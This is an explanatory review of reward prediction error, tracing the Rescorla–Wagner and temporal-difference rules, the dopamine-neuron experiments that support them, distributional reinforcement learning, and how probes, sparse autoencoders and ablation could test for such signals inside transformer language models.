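# How far reward prediction error findings in brains transfer to transformer internals

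## Temporal-difference learning and the inside of a transformer

A reward prediction error (RPE) is the difference between the reward a learner receives, or newly has reason to expect, and the reward it had predicted. The idea comes from experiments on animal learning. Computer scientists later built it into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards instead of worked examples. In the 1990s, neuroscientists reported that many dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in a pattern much like the error signal in one of these algorithms (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*). Since 2024, researchers have reported the same kind of signal inside language models. Comparing the two signals requires some knowledge of the algorithm and of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

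### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Ivan Pavlov repeatedly rang a bell before giving a dog meat powder, until the dog salivated at the bell alone. Experiments by Leon Kamin in the 1960s suggested that animals learn such links when an outcome differs from what they predicted, and that closeness in time is not enough to explain the learning. Kamin trained rats on one cue until they had fully learned what followed it, then added a second cue alongside the first and kept the outcome the same. The rats learned little about the second cue even though the outcome followed it every time, an effect psychologists call blocking.

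Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the suggestion into a formula in 1972. In the simplified form that Daw and Tobler (2014) use in their textbook chapter *Value Learning through Reinforcement*, the learner holds a prediction V for each cue and adds up the predictions of all the cues present. When the trial ends with a reward r (which may be zero), the learner computes an error δ and corrects each of those cues by a fraction of it:

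δ = r − (sum of V over the cues present)

V(cue) ← V(cue) + αδ

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The original version has two rates, one for the cue and one for the outcome (Navarro, *RW1972*). Blocking follows from the sum. If the old cue already predicts 1 and the reward is 1, the error is zero, and the new cue stays at zero. The sum also predicts over-expectation, a less obvious effect that Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017) describe in *The Dopamine Prediction Error*. A learner is trained on two cues separately until each predicts one food pellet, then gets both cues together with a single pellet. It predicts two pellets, so the error is −1, and both cues lose value even though food still follows them.

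Rearranging the update gives V ← (1 − α)V + αr, so the prediction is a running average of past rewards in which the latest counts most and the weight of older rewards decays exponentially. If a cue brings reward on half of its trials, V fluctuates around 0.5.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one event, so it doesn't represent timing within the trial. It also gets second-order conditioning wrong. Suppose a dog has learned to expect meat after a bell, and an experimenter then plays a click together with the bell and gives no meat. The dog can come to salivate at the click, but under the rule the error is negative, so the click should lose value.

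### The temporal-difference error

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto removed both limits in the 1980s by letting the learner predict from moment to moment. Each moment is a state, and the value of a state is the total future reward that the learner can expect from it, with later rewards usually discounted:

V(state) = expected value of (r now + γ × r one step later + γ² × r two steps later + …)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) gives three interpretations of it. γ may reflect the learner's preference for earlier rewards, imply a chance of 1 − γ that the episode ends at each step, or serve to make learning less noisy.

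Everything after the first term in that sum is the value of the next state, discounted once. So if the values are right, the value of a state equals, on average, the reward there plus γ times the value of the state that follows. If they are wrong, the two sides differ, and the difference is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(previous state)

The learner uses it to correct the earlier prediction:

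V(previous state) ← V(previous state) + αδ

Both values in the error are the learner's own current estimates, so it can learn at every step without waiting for the final outcome. Daw and Tobler use the example of American football, where a good play can score no points but still bring the team closer to scoring. The reward is zero, but the error is positive because the new field position has a higher value than the old one. The same thing happens with the click and the bell if the click comes first. The bell's arrival raises the expected reward, and the click gains value from that increase.

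A learner that also has to choose actions can store Q-values, each the value of taking a particular action in a particular state. The error has the same form, with Q in place of V. In Q-learning, a common version, the next-state term uses the value of the best action available in that state. Setting γ to zero removes this term, leaving the Rescorla–Wagner error.

### One cue and one reward

Suppose a cue arrives at unpredictable moments and is followed by one unit of reward. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let the cue's value start at zero. The value of the time before the cue stays at zero because the learner cannot predict when the cue will come. Daw and Tobler make the same simplification.

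When the cue appears on trial 1, the error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, because the cue has no value yet. When the reward arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the learner raises the cue's value by half of that, to 0.5. On trial 2 the cue produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, because the learner now expects that much more reward than it did before the cue. The learner already expects half the reward when it arrives, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the cue's value rises to 0.75. The table continues to trial 3 and includes a second version of that trial, in which the experimenter withholds the reward.

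| Trial | Value of cue at start | Error at cue | Error at time of reward | Value of cue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 3, reward omitted | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.375 |

By trial 10 the errors are about 0.998 at the cue and 0.002 at the reward. The cue's value is added in the first error and subtracted in the second, so the two always sum to the reward the animal received, which is 1 on a rewarded trial and 0 on the omission trial.

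In the example, the error jumps straight from reward to cue because there are no steps between them. With more steps, the error moves back gradually, as Jensen's simulations show. If we add one state halfway between cue and reward, the same arithmetic gives errors on trial 2 of 0 at the cue, 0.5 at the halfway point and 0.5 at the reward. On trial 3, the errors are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

Other signals overlap with the TD error, but the table shows how to tell them apart. On trial 3, a reward signal would be 0 at the cue and 1 when the reward came, however well the learner had predicted it. A value signal would rise to 0.75 at the cue and stay there until the reward. The TD error is also 0.75 at the cue, so a measurement at the cue alone cannot distinguish it from value, but the error drops back to zero during the wait, when nothing new happens. The signals differ more clearly when the reward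 is omitted. The reward signal stays at zero, the value signal falls to zero, the TD error goes below zero, and an unsigned surprise signal would rise.

### Inside a transformer

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The software around the model writes a paragraph by repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the text and running the model again.

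Inside a transformer, each token first becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this process that most later work uses. Each layer computes something from the token's vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream. The layers alternate between two kinds. Attention layers copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, and MLP layers work on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into probabilities. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B, whose residual stream holds 8,192 numbers per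 token and passes through 80 blocks of layers.

With this layout, the old prediction in a TD error would typically be in the vectors of earlier tokens, and the reward would be in the vector of the token that represents it. To compute the error, the transformer would need an attention layer to copy the old prediction to the reward token and a later step to subtract it.

A neuron in the brain is a cell with its own inputs and output. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026), which introduced the term "dopamine neurons" for parts of a language model, uses "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the model's internal vector, one of thousands. Every layer can add to that coordinate, so it is closer to one entry in a shared sum than to a cell. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the layers to match would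 leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The network's design therefore gives no single coordinate a special role. Training may still do so, but only experiments can show whether it does. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is true of brain cells as well as artificial ones.

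### Probes, sparse autoencoders and ablation

A probe is a small network trained to read a chosen quantity out of a model's internal vectors. Researchers collect many vectors, label each with that quantity, such as the chance that the model's answer will turn out correct, and train the probe to predict the label. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the open problems with the method. Probing for the TD error has a further problem, because the error is a simple sum of a reward and two values. If a vector holds those three quantities separately, a probe can add them up itself and return an error that the model never computed.

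A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to approximate a model's internal vector as a combination of a few active features, called latents. In the notation of *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), an encoder turns the vector h into a list of latents z, and a decoder approximates h as b + Dz, where each column of D is the direction in the vector space for one latent. Training penalises both reconstruction error and latent activity. Researchers then search for a latent that rises and falls with the quantity of interest. A match is still only a correlation, and an inactive latent does not prove that the information is missing, since an SAE can split one concept across several latents or fold it into a more specialised one.

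Ablation tests for a causal role. The researcher sets chosen units or features to zero, or to their average, and measures what changes; some papers call this lesioning. An SAE's rebuilt vector never quite equals the original, so if the researcher swaps in the rebuilt vector with one latent removed, any damage may come from the swap and not from the removal. Lamsiyah and colleagues avoid this by adding only the intended change, h + D(z′ − z), where z′ is the altered list of latents. Even with this edit, the new vector may fall outside the range that later layers normally receive and break things unrelated to the feature. The model may also have a second route to the same result, in which case removing a feature it uses changes nothing.

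### Learning in weights and learning in context

A language model can learn in two places. One is its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes. During training, a separate program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the training program scores the model's answers, often subtracts the score it predicted, and adjusts the weights so that answers that scored better than predicted become more likely. The difference between the actual and predicted scores is a reward prediction error, and some training methods use a full TD error. But the training program computes the error outside the network, so none of the network's layers has to represent it.

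The other place is the context, the text the model is given. In in-context learning, the model gets better at a task within one prompt while its weights stay fixed. For example, a prompt might list choices between left and right with the points each one earned, and the model's later choices might improve as the list grows. Only the text and the vectors that the layers compute from it change from one choice to the next, so if the model does something like TD learning here, it has to do so in those vectors.

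A transformer can make better choices in context without computing a prediction error. An animal that has updated its prediction can forget the individual rewards, but a transformer's attention layers can still access all of them. The Rescorla–Wagner prediction is a weighted average of past rewards, so a model could calculate it directly. After three rewarded trials in the worked example, the weighted rewards add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875, the same value the table reaches using three errors. Better choices in context are therefore weak evidence that a model computes an error.

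The model studies examine signals inside networks whose weights stay fixed. Demircan and colleagues studied a Llama model, already trained to predict text, as it played simple reward games within a prompt. Xu and colleagues trained probes on the vectors of reasoning models, which changed the probes but not the models. The signals in these networks therefore did not alter the networks' connections during these experiments, whereas the dopamine hypothesis holds that the error alters connections between brain cells. The closest a fixed network could come is to use an error on one token to revise a prediction carried in the vectors of later tokens.

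The TD account of dopamine predicts when the signal will appear, whether it will rise or fall, how large it will be and what it will change. What would have to be true of a signal inside a transformer for it to be the same computation?

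## The case that dopamine neurons signal a temporal-difference error

A rhesus macaque has fewer than 200,000 midbrain dopamine neurons, according to *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* (Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer, 2017). Most lie in two neighbouring areas, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra. Their axons reach much of the brain, including the frontal cortex and the striatum, a large, deep structure that helps to select actions.

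*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) listed the reasons researchers already had for linking dopamine neurons to reward. Rats press a bar to electrically stimulate pathways connected with these neurons, often in preference to food, and rats given drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for a food pellet. Neither finding showed what the neurons compute. The case that they signal a temporal-difference (TD) error rests on a series of experiments, most of which ruled out a simpler signal that could have produced the earlier results.

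### From the juice to the light

In the task that Schultz and colleagues described, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the burst came after the light instead of the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell well below its resting rate at the moment the juice would have come. That moment was more than a second after the light, and nothing the monkey could see or hear marked it.

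This pattern matches the worked example in the previous section, and the dip is the hardest part to explain in any other way. A cell that reacted only to events could not have reacted to the absence of one, so something in the brain must have kept track of what was due and when. In a follow-up experiment, the juice came half a second early or late, and the neurons fired a burst in both cases. They dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late. A learner that only counted the time since the light would have dipped after early juice too, so the early juice seems to have cancelled the prediction.

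Each of these responses appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons. A small piece of apple had the same effect as juice, but puffs of air to the hand did not trigger the burst. Because the neurons behaved so similarly, Schultz and colleagues proposed that they broadcast a single number, though later work found that they differ in how optimistic their predictions are.

Of the results so far, only the burst at the light separates the TD error from the simpler Rescorla–Wagner error. A chain of cues separates them more clearly. If one light predicts a second light, which predicts juice, a TD learner should have an error only at the first light after training. Monkey recordings reviewed by Alikaya and colleagues show this pattern. *Updating dopamine reward signals*, another review, describes a multistep task in which the total reward still to come was highest in the middle of the sequence.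 The dopamine responses closely followed the TD errors calculated for each step, so they reflected several future rewards, not only the next one.

Temporal-difference learning predicts that the error moves gradually back from reward to cue, but this went unconfirmed for a long time. In the classic recordings, the burst at the reward shrank and the burst at the cue grew, with no burst at the times in between. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* reported a further discrepancy in recordings from dopamine axons in the ventral striatum of mice. The response to a predicted reward fell within a single session, but the response to the cue took weeks to develop, long after the mice had begun to lick in anticipation.

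Amo and colleagues (2022) then found the backward shift that had been missing. As mice learned to link a cue with a delayed reward, the dopamine response moved gradually from the time of the reward toward the cue. The shift appeared in both the activity of the cells and dopamine release in the ventral striatum. This makes the late response to the cue less surprising, because the model in the 1997 simulation also learned the timing of the reward well before any response reached the earliest cue. The error first had to move backward through the delay. It is still unclear why the animals' behaviour changes so long before the cue response develops.

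### Bursts, dips and the floor at zero

*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (Schultz, 2019) states the standard rule. Dopamine neurons fire faster for one or two hundred milliseconds when a reward or cue is better than predicted, keep firing at the same rate when it is as good as predicted, and briefly fire more slowly when it is worse.

Bayer and Glimcher (2005), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, tested whether the size of the neurons' response, as well as its direction, matched a reward prediction error. Two monkeys had four seconds to move their eyes to a target. Moving within a hidden window of time earned them between 0.2 and 0.28 ml of water, with more for moving later in the window. The window shifted without warning about every hundred trials. Because the rewards kept changing, Bayer and Glimcher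 could find which weighted sum of the current reward and the ten before it best predicted a neuron's firing just after the outcome.

If the neurons signalled plain reward, their firing would depend only on the current trial's reward. A Rescorla–Wagner error subtracts a running average of past rewards from the current one, so earlier rewards would have negative weights that shrink exponentially with each trial back. The recordings showed this second pattern, with a learning rate of about 0.7. At that rate, the error is the current reward minus 0.7 of the last one, 0.21 of the one before and 0.063 of the one before that. Reward history had a significant effect on 44 of the 50 neurons. The fit to single neurons was moderate, explaining 29% of the variation in firing on average.

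The neurons' firing tracked the prediction error only when the error was positive. When the reward fell well short of the average, the neurons went silent, so a larger shortfall could not reduce their firing further. They fired about five spikes a second at rest, and Bayer and Glimcher counted spikes over 150 milliseconds, so a resting neuron averaged less than one spike per count. On trials with firing below the resting rate, past rewards had no significant effect.

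Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) pointed out in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* that the floor also distorts averages. Suppose an animal gets a reward on half of its trials, so the errors of +0.5 and −0.5 average to zero. If the burst adds ten spikes a second and the dip can remove only four, the average firing rate still rises by three.

Nearly all the negative errors in Bayer and Glimcher's data came from trials with no water, so it is hard to say how the neurons respond to smaller negative errors. The neurons might also encode the size of a negative error in how long they pause firing, which Alikaya and colleagues put at 200 to 500 milliseconds. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* reports that differences between dips in the dopamine signal remained detectable near the signal's lower limit. The direction of the response to a bad outcome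 is therefore well established, but its scale is much less certain.

How researchers choose their neurons also matters. Bayer and Glimcher classed a cell as dopaminergic partly because it responded to unpredicted juice, which builds some of the expected result into the sample. The older method of identification still has independent support. Alikaya and colleagues counted 85 cells that various laboratories had identified as dopaminergic and then tested with apomorphine, a drug that suppresses dopamine neurons. The drug suppressed 77 of them, and none of 39 other cells.

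Researchers can avoid the problem with a newer method, in which they make only a mouse's dopamine neurons sensitive to light and then keep the cells that fire when the light flashes. Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, report that cells identified this way show the same pattern. However, the response to a fully predicted reward, which disappears in monkeys, usually only shrinks in mice, perhaps because mice judge time less precisely or have had less training.

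The prediction-error pattern is clearer in the population than in single cells. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports recordings from 44 neurons in rats. Firing in the group as a whole shifted up for unexpected rewards and down for omitted ones, but only 13 neurons showed a significant rise and only 7 a significant fall.

The sign of the response is also the best way to tell a prediction error from surprise. In an experiment Schultz describes, monkeys got juice on 75% of trials. Their dopamine neurons fired more when the juice came and less when it did not. The experimenters then replaced the juice with a picture unrelated to reward, shown equally often. The neurons again fired more when the picture appeared, but they did not fire less when it was missing. The early part of a dopamine response begins 50 to 90 milliseconds after an event and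 reflects how novel or physically intense the event is. The prediction error comes in a later part. Someone who measured only the early part, or only responses to events that happened, could easily confuse surprise with prediction error.

### Blocking

Dopamine neurons might come to fire at any cue that has often appeared shortly before a reward, with no error involved. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) tested this with Kamin's blocking design in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*.

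The experimenters first showed monkeys picture A, which was always followed by juice, and picture B, which never was. Then they showed a new picture X together with A, and a new picture Y together with B, and juice followed both pairs equally often. The monkeys already expected juice when they saw A, so the juice after A and X did not surprise them, but the juice after B and Y did. Finally, the experimenters showed X and Y alone, without juice, and recorded 85 dopamine neurons.

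| | Picture X | Picture Y |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in training with | A, which already predicted juice | B, which did not |
| Error at the juice during training | About zero | Positive at first |
| Median time spent licking in the test | 0 ms | 323 ms |
| Neurons that responded to the picture | 16 of 85 | 55 of 85 |
| Neurons that dipped when no juice followed | 1 of 85 | 30 of 85 |

The neurons' responses during learning also fit the theory. Early in the paired training, the juice activated 19 of 38 neurons when it followed B and Y, and 9 of the same 38 when it followed A and X. When the experimenters unexpectedly gave juice after X alone, all three neurons they tested fired a burst. The monkeys' eye movements showed that they had looked at all four pictures, so they had not overlooked X.

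Sixteen neurons did respond to X, although the theory, read strictly, predicts no response. Thirteen of them had also responded to B before it was ever paired with juice. Waelti and colleagues concluded that these cells were generalising from the rewarded pictures to others that resembled them. That seems likely, since half of the responses to X were a small burst followed immediately by a dip, as if an initial response were being corrected.

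### Subtraction

The TD error requires expectation to reduce the response to a reward by subtraction, but blocking shows only that expectation reduces it. Suppose unexpected rewards of 2, 4 and 8 drops produce responses of 2, 4 and 8. If the brain subtracts an expectation of 2 drops, the responses become 0, 2 and 6. If expectation instead halves every response, they become 1, 2 and 4. Both rules reduce the response to an expected reward, so distinguishing them requires testing more than one reward size.

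Eshel and colleagues (2015) gave mice expected and unexpected rewards of several sizes and found that expectation lowered dopamine responses by subtraction. Part of the subtracted signal comes from nearby inhibitory GABA neurons, which make up most of the non-dopaminergic cells in the VTA. According to Bech and colleagues, these neurons fire according to the reward the animal expects and hardly react when it arrives or fails to arrive. When researchers used light to change the GABA neurons' activity, the dopamine response also changed by subtraction. So the prediction is a separate signal, and experimenters can alter the error by altering the prediction.

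### Switching dopamine neurons on and off

Every result about the dopamine response so far could also hold for a signal that the brain computes but does not use. Bayer and Glimcher came close to finding such a case. Their highly trained monkeys had settled on a fixed way of searching for the hidden window, and the error on one trial had no systematic relation to how the monkey changed its timing on the next, yet the neurons still signalled errors. To show that the signal drives learning, researchers had to produce or remove it themselves within the fraction of a second when it normally occurs. Optogenetics, which switches genetically targeted neurons on or off with light, made that possible.

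Steinberg and colleagues (2013) used blocking because in it an animal gets a reward and learns nothing. As Nasser and colleagues describe the experiment, rats first learned that cue A brought food, and then the experimenters presented A together with a second cue, X. They stimulated the dopamine neurons in the VTA as the food arrived, adding the burst that a positive error would have caused. In a later test without stimulation, the rats responded more to X. Neither the food nor the cues had changed, so the learning must have come from the added burst.

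Some psychologists object that animals in blocking experiments do learn about X but fail to show it, because they compare X with the stronger cue A during the test. If so, the weak neural response to X in Waelti's monkeys would reflect that comparison rather than a lack of learning. Nasser and colleagues count the stimulation result against this view, because a burst during training changed what the animals did in a test without stimulation.

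Chang and colleagues (2016) did the reverse, silencing dopamine neurons to see whether rats would respond less to a cue. A natural negative error could have the same effect, so they had to rule one out. They altered the over-expectation procedure, in which two cues that each predict one food pellet are presented together with a single pellet. They gave two pellets instead, so the natural error was zero and both cues should have kept their value. When they briefly silenced the neurons as the pellets arrived, the rats later responded less to both cues, as they do after the usual single pellet. A short pause in firing can therefore cause learning, even if it carries limited information because firing rates cannot fall below zero.

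Both experiments manipulated the signal at the time of reward, but the burst at the cue is the part of the theory specific to TD learning. As the worked example showed, a cue's value and the TD error are the same size when the cue appears, so the burst could signal either one. To separate these interpretations, Maes and colleagues (2020) silenced dopamine neurons in rats at the start of a trained cue, in two tasks where the interpretations lead to different results.

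One task was second-order conditioning, where the rat can learn about a new cue only from the positive error at the trained cue that follows it. Silencing the neurons at the trained cue prevented this learning. The other task was blocking. If the burst at the trained cue carried the rat's prediction of food, silencing it should have removed the prediction, made the food surprising again and let the rat learn about the added cue. Blocking still occurred, so the rats evidently still expected the food and the burst was not their prediction. A review, *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors*, also concludes from inhibition experiments of this kind that the neurons carry the error and not the expected reward.

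Stimulation has similar effects in monkeys and also changes the dopamine neurons' own responses. In work that Schultz reviews, one picture led to juice and another led to the same juice plus a flash of light that excited the dopamine neurons. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkey came to prefer the picture paired with stimulation, and the dopamine neurons came to respond more strongly to it. The added burst had raised the prediction tied to that picture, which increased the error signal when the picture appeared, as the TD update requires.

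These experiments show that brief, well-timed changes in dopamine can cause learning, and that in at least one task learning fails without them. Researchers disagree about whether a cue gains value or only becomes linked to what follows it. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports experiments that support the second view.

### A circuit that takes the difference

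In 1997, Schultz and colleagues worked out what a brain would need to use a TD error: a measure of reward, a signal for the change in predicted reward from one moment to the next, a place to add the two, and a route to carry the sum back to where predictions are made. They assumed that the change in prediction was computed before it reached the dopamine neurons, but for nearly thirty years nobody knew where.

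Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for such a circuit in mice. They focused on neurons that carry the D1 dopamine receptor in the lateral nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives strong dopamine signals. Because a natural reward sets off learning all over the brain, they began with an artificial one. An odour was followed on 75% of trials by a pulse of light that made dopamine axons in this region release dopamine, at a strength matched to a drop of water.

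Over days of training, the dopamine neurons developed a burst at the odour, a dip when the light pulse did not come and a weaker response when it did. The D1 neurons instead came to fire more during the odour, kept firing through the wait and did not react to the dopamine itself, as expected of a value signal. The burst and dip in the dopamine neurons were small, only about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water.

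The main experiment used mice with no such training. Campbell and colleagues drove the D1 neurons with seven patterns of light, including steady trains of pulses, a rising ramp and a falling one. The D1 neurons followed the patterns faithfully, but the dopamine neurons instead fired a burst when the stimulation began, peaking between 50 and 100 milliseconds later, and then showed a delayed inhibition. Adding a quick positive response to a slower negative one amounts to subtracting the value a moment ago from the current value.

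A simple rate of change would look similar, and the steady trains tell the two apart. When value is constant and no reward comes, a rate of change is zero, whereas the TD error is

δ = γV − V = −(1 − γ)V

which is negative as long as γ is below 1. During long trains the dopamine neurons settled below their resting rate, and further below it when the stimulation was stronger. From this Campbell and colleagues could estimate the discount factor. They got 0.53 per second, close to a figure of 0.56 from an earlier study of mice, although another study had found about 0.9. A mathematical model with one temporal difference predicted the responses well, and adding further ones brought no improvement.

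They also checked that the circuit matters for natural rewards. In mice trained to expect water after an odour, they silenced the lateral nucleus accumbens with a drug. The dopamine response to the odour shrank and the response to the predicted water grew sharply, while the response to unpredicted water did not change. Lowering V in the TD equation would have the same effects, because V is added at the cue and subtracted at the reward.

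The D1 neurons are inhibitory, so the burst is unexpected. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the D1 neurons also inhibit other inhibitory neurons, which would reduce the inhibition of the dopamine neurons, but they have not traced the pathway.

Other researchers welcomed the result but had reservations, which Mesa (2026) reported in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, an article in the magazine *The Transmitter*. Vijay Namboodiri proposed a rival theory, ANCCR, in which dopamine marks events whose causes are worth looking back for. He said the findings do not "totally rule out" his theory, because it also involves a difference between the current state and the previous one. Kauê Costa pointed out that the mice were awake, so other brain regions could have contributed, and that the researchers measured facial movements after odour training. Evidence that the stimulation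 changed the animals' choices would make a stronger case. Nathaniel Daw noted that nobody yet knows how the brain determines what a reward is worth, or how the different areas that receive the error use it. Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory did the work, does not claim that all reward learning depends on TD learning, or even on dopamine.

Costa's point about choices is the most serious of these for the claim that the loop is sufficient for learning. It matters less for the narrower claim that the circuit computes a temporal difference, which rests on stimulating D1 neurons in untrained mice. Stimulation supports that claim in a way recordings alone could not, because the experimenters set the value signal themselves and observed the resulting difference.

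### The criteria

The experiments yield seven criteria for calling a signal a TD error:

1. The signal occurs at an unexpected reward and, as learning proceeds, moves back to the earliest cue that reliably predicts the reward.
2. It rises when an outcome is better than predicted, stays at baseline when the outcome is as predicted, and falls below baseline when the outcome is worse, at the moment when the reward was due.
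3. It depends on prediction and not on pairing, so that two cues with the same history of reward differ if only one of them came before a surprising reward.
4. Its size equals the reward, plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the previous one.
5. It differs from reward, value and surprise in situations where those signals would behave differently.
6. Adding the signal at the right moment causes learning that would not otherwise occur, and removing it prevents learning that would.
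7. An identifiable mechanism takes in a separate value signal and produces the difference between its present and its earlier level.

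## Dopamine neurons as a code for the whole distribution of reward

In the standard form of the theory, every dopamine neuron subtracts the same prediction, the average reward, so all of them should send nearly the same signal. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) proposed instead that each neuron has its own prediction. Some predictions are above the average and some are below it, and together they describe the distribution of possible rewards. The idea comes from distributional reinforcement learning, a method computer scientists had developed for artificial agents.

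### How a set of predictors learns a distribution

A standard learner applies the same learning rate to good and bad surprises. A distributional learner has many predictors, each with one rate for positive errors, α⁺, and another for negative errors, α⁻:

V ← V + α⁺δ if δ is above zero

V ← V + α⁻δ if δ is zero or below

If a cue brings a reward of 0 or 10 with equal chance, the average reward is 5. A predictor starts at 5, with learning rates of 0.1 for positive errors and 0.3 for negative ones. A reward of 10 raises its prediction by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and a reward of 0 lowers it by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the prediction falls over many trials. It settles around 2.5, where a reward of 10 adds 0.1 × 7.5 = 0.75 and a reward of 0 removes 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. A predictor with equal rates settles around 5, and one with rates of 0.3 for positive errors and 0.1 for negative ones settles around 7.5.

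Predictors that settle above the average are called optimistic, and those that settle below it are called pessimistic. If the next reward is 6, the errors in this example are +3.5, +1 and −1.5, so the same reward is higher than two of the predictions and lower than the third. The level at which a predictor settles is called its reversal point because its error changes from negative to positive at that reward size.

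The next table gives the levels for four reward schedules, all with an average of 5.

| Rewards | Predictor with rates 1:3 | Predictor with rates 1:1 | Predictor with rates 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 or 6, equal chance | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 0 or 10, equal chance | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 20 on a quarter of trials, otherwise 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

A standard learner would store a 5 for every row. Together, the three predictors distinguish all four schedules, and more predictors would describe each schedule in more detail. The levels the predictors settle at are called expectiles. If they learned only from the sign of each error, not its size, they would settle at quantiles instead, such as the level that three quarters of rewards fall below.

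For rewards that come later, each predictor i uses the temporal-difference (TD) error with one change:

δᵢ = r + γVⱼ(next state) − Vᵢ(previous state)

Here Vⱼ is a random draw from all the predictions for the next state, which passes their spread back to the earlier state.

Dabney and colleagues report that distributional learning can improve the performance of deep learning agents by a factor of two or more. It helps even when the agent still chooses its actions by average reward. In one of their simulations, a standard network and a distributional network predicted the reward from a picture of a dog or a bird. Birds always brought 1 point, and dogs brought −1 or 3 with equal chance, so both averaged 1. Only the distributional network developed internal features that separated dogs from birds. When dogs began to bring 3 points every time, the distributional network adjusted much faster than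 the standard one.

### Reversal points in mouse dopamine neurons

Dabney and colleagues tested the idea in the brain by re-analysing recordings that Eshel and colleagues had made. Six mice received drops of water in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in random order. The analysis covered 40 neurons identified as dopaminergic using flashes of light. It used their firing from 200 to 600 milliseconds after the water arrived, because the earliest part of the response was a burst regardless of drop size.

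Some neurons switched from dip to burst between the two smallest drops, and others between the two largest. If they all subtracted the average, they would switch at about the same drop size. After a drop of 5 microlitres, 13 neurons fired significantly above their resting rate and 10 significantly below it. Differences between animals do not explain this, since in the mouse with the most recorded neurons, 6 of 16 fired significantly above and 5 significantly below. The spread was also more than noise, because the drop size at which a neuron switched in one half of the trials predicted where it switched in the other half, with a correlation of 0.58.

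In a second task, five other mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Under the standard theory, every neuron's response to the 50% odour should fall at the same relative position between its responses to the other two. Of 31 neurons, 10 responded to the 50% odour significantly more like the 90% odour and 9 significantly more like the 10% odour. Chance would produce about 3 such neurons in total. The nearby GABA neurons, which probably supply the prediction, showed the same mixture. Most sessions yielded only one neuron, so the differences could have come from how keen a mouse was on a given day. But the relative position of the 50% response did not follow the mice's licking, and four neurons recorded at the same moment also differed from one another.

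The theory also predicts that an optimistic neuron should respond more steeply above its reversal point than below it, because an optimistic predictor gives more weight to positive errors. Dabney and colleagues measured both slopes for each neuron and found this relation, with a correlation of 0.41 in a version of the analysis that they designed to guard against a false positive.

Finally, they treated each neuron's reversal point and slopes as one expectile and searched for the reward distribution that best fitted all of them. This distribution had several of the same peaks as the one the mice had experienced. When they shifted the slopes so that they no longer corresponded to the reversal points, the match became much worse. The search assumes the distributional learning rule, so the match shows that the recordings are consistent with the rule but doesn't exclude other explanations.

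Eshel and colleagues had studied the same neurons and concluded almost the opposite, that the neurons share one response curve and differ only in its height. Dabney and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to timing. A shared curve explains 80% of the variation in responses over the full 600 milliseconds, but only 40% once the first 200 milliseconds are left out. The neurons therefore differ most clearly in the later part of the response, which carries the prediction error.

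Simulations show why the correlation between reversal points and slopes matters more than the spread of reversal points. Reversal points differ reliably if every neuron uses the same prediction but adds its own fixed offset when the reward arrives. They can also seem to differ if the neurons are noisy and their responses level off at high rates. Neither model produces the positive correlation, and the second produces a negative one. A missing correlation would be harder to interpret, because the unequal weighting could happen after the dopamine neurons fire. If the receiving synapses learned at different rates from bursts and dips, the predictions would still spread out, but the firing slopes would not reflect the unequal weighting.

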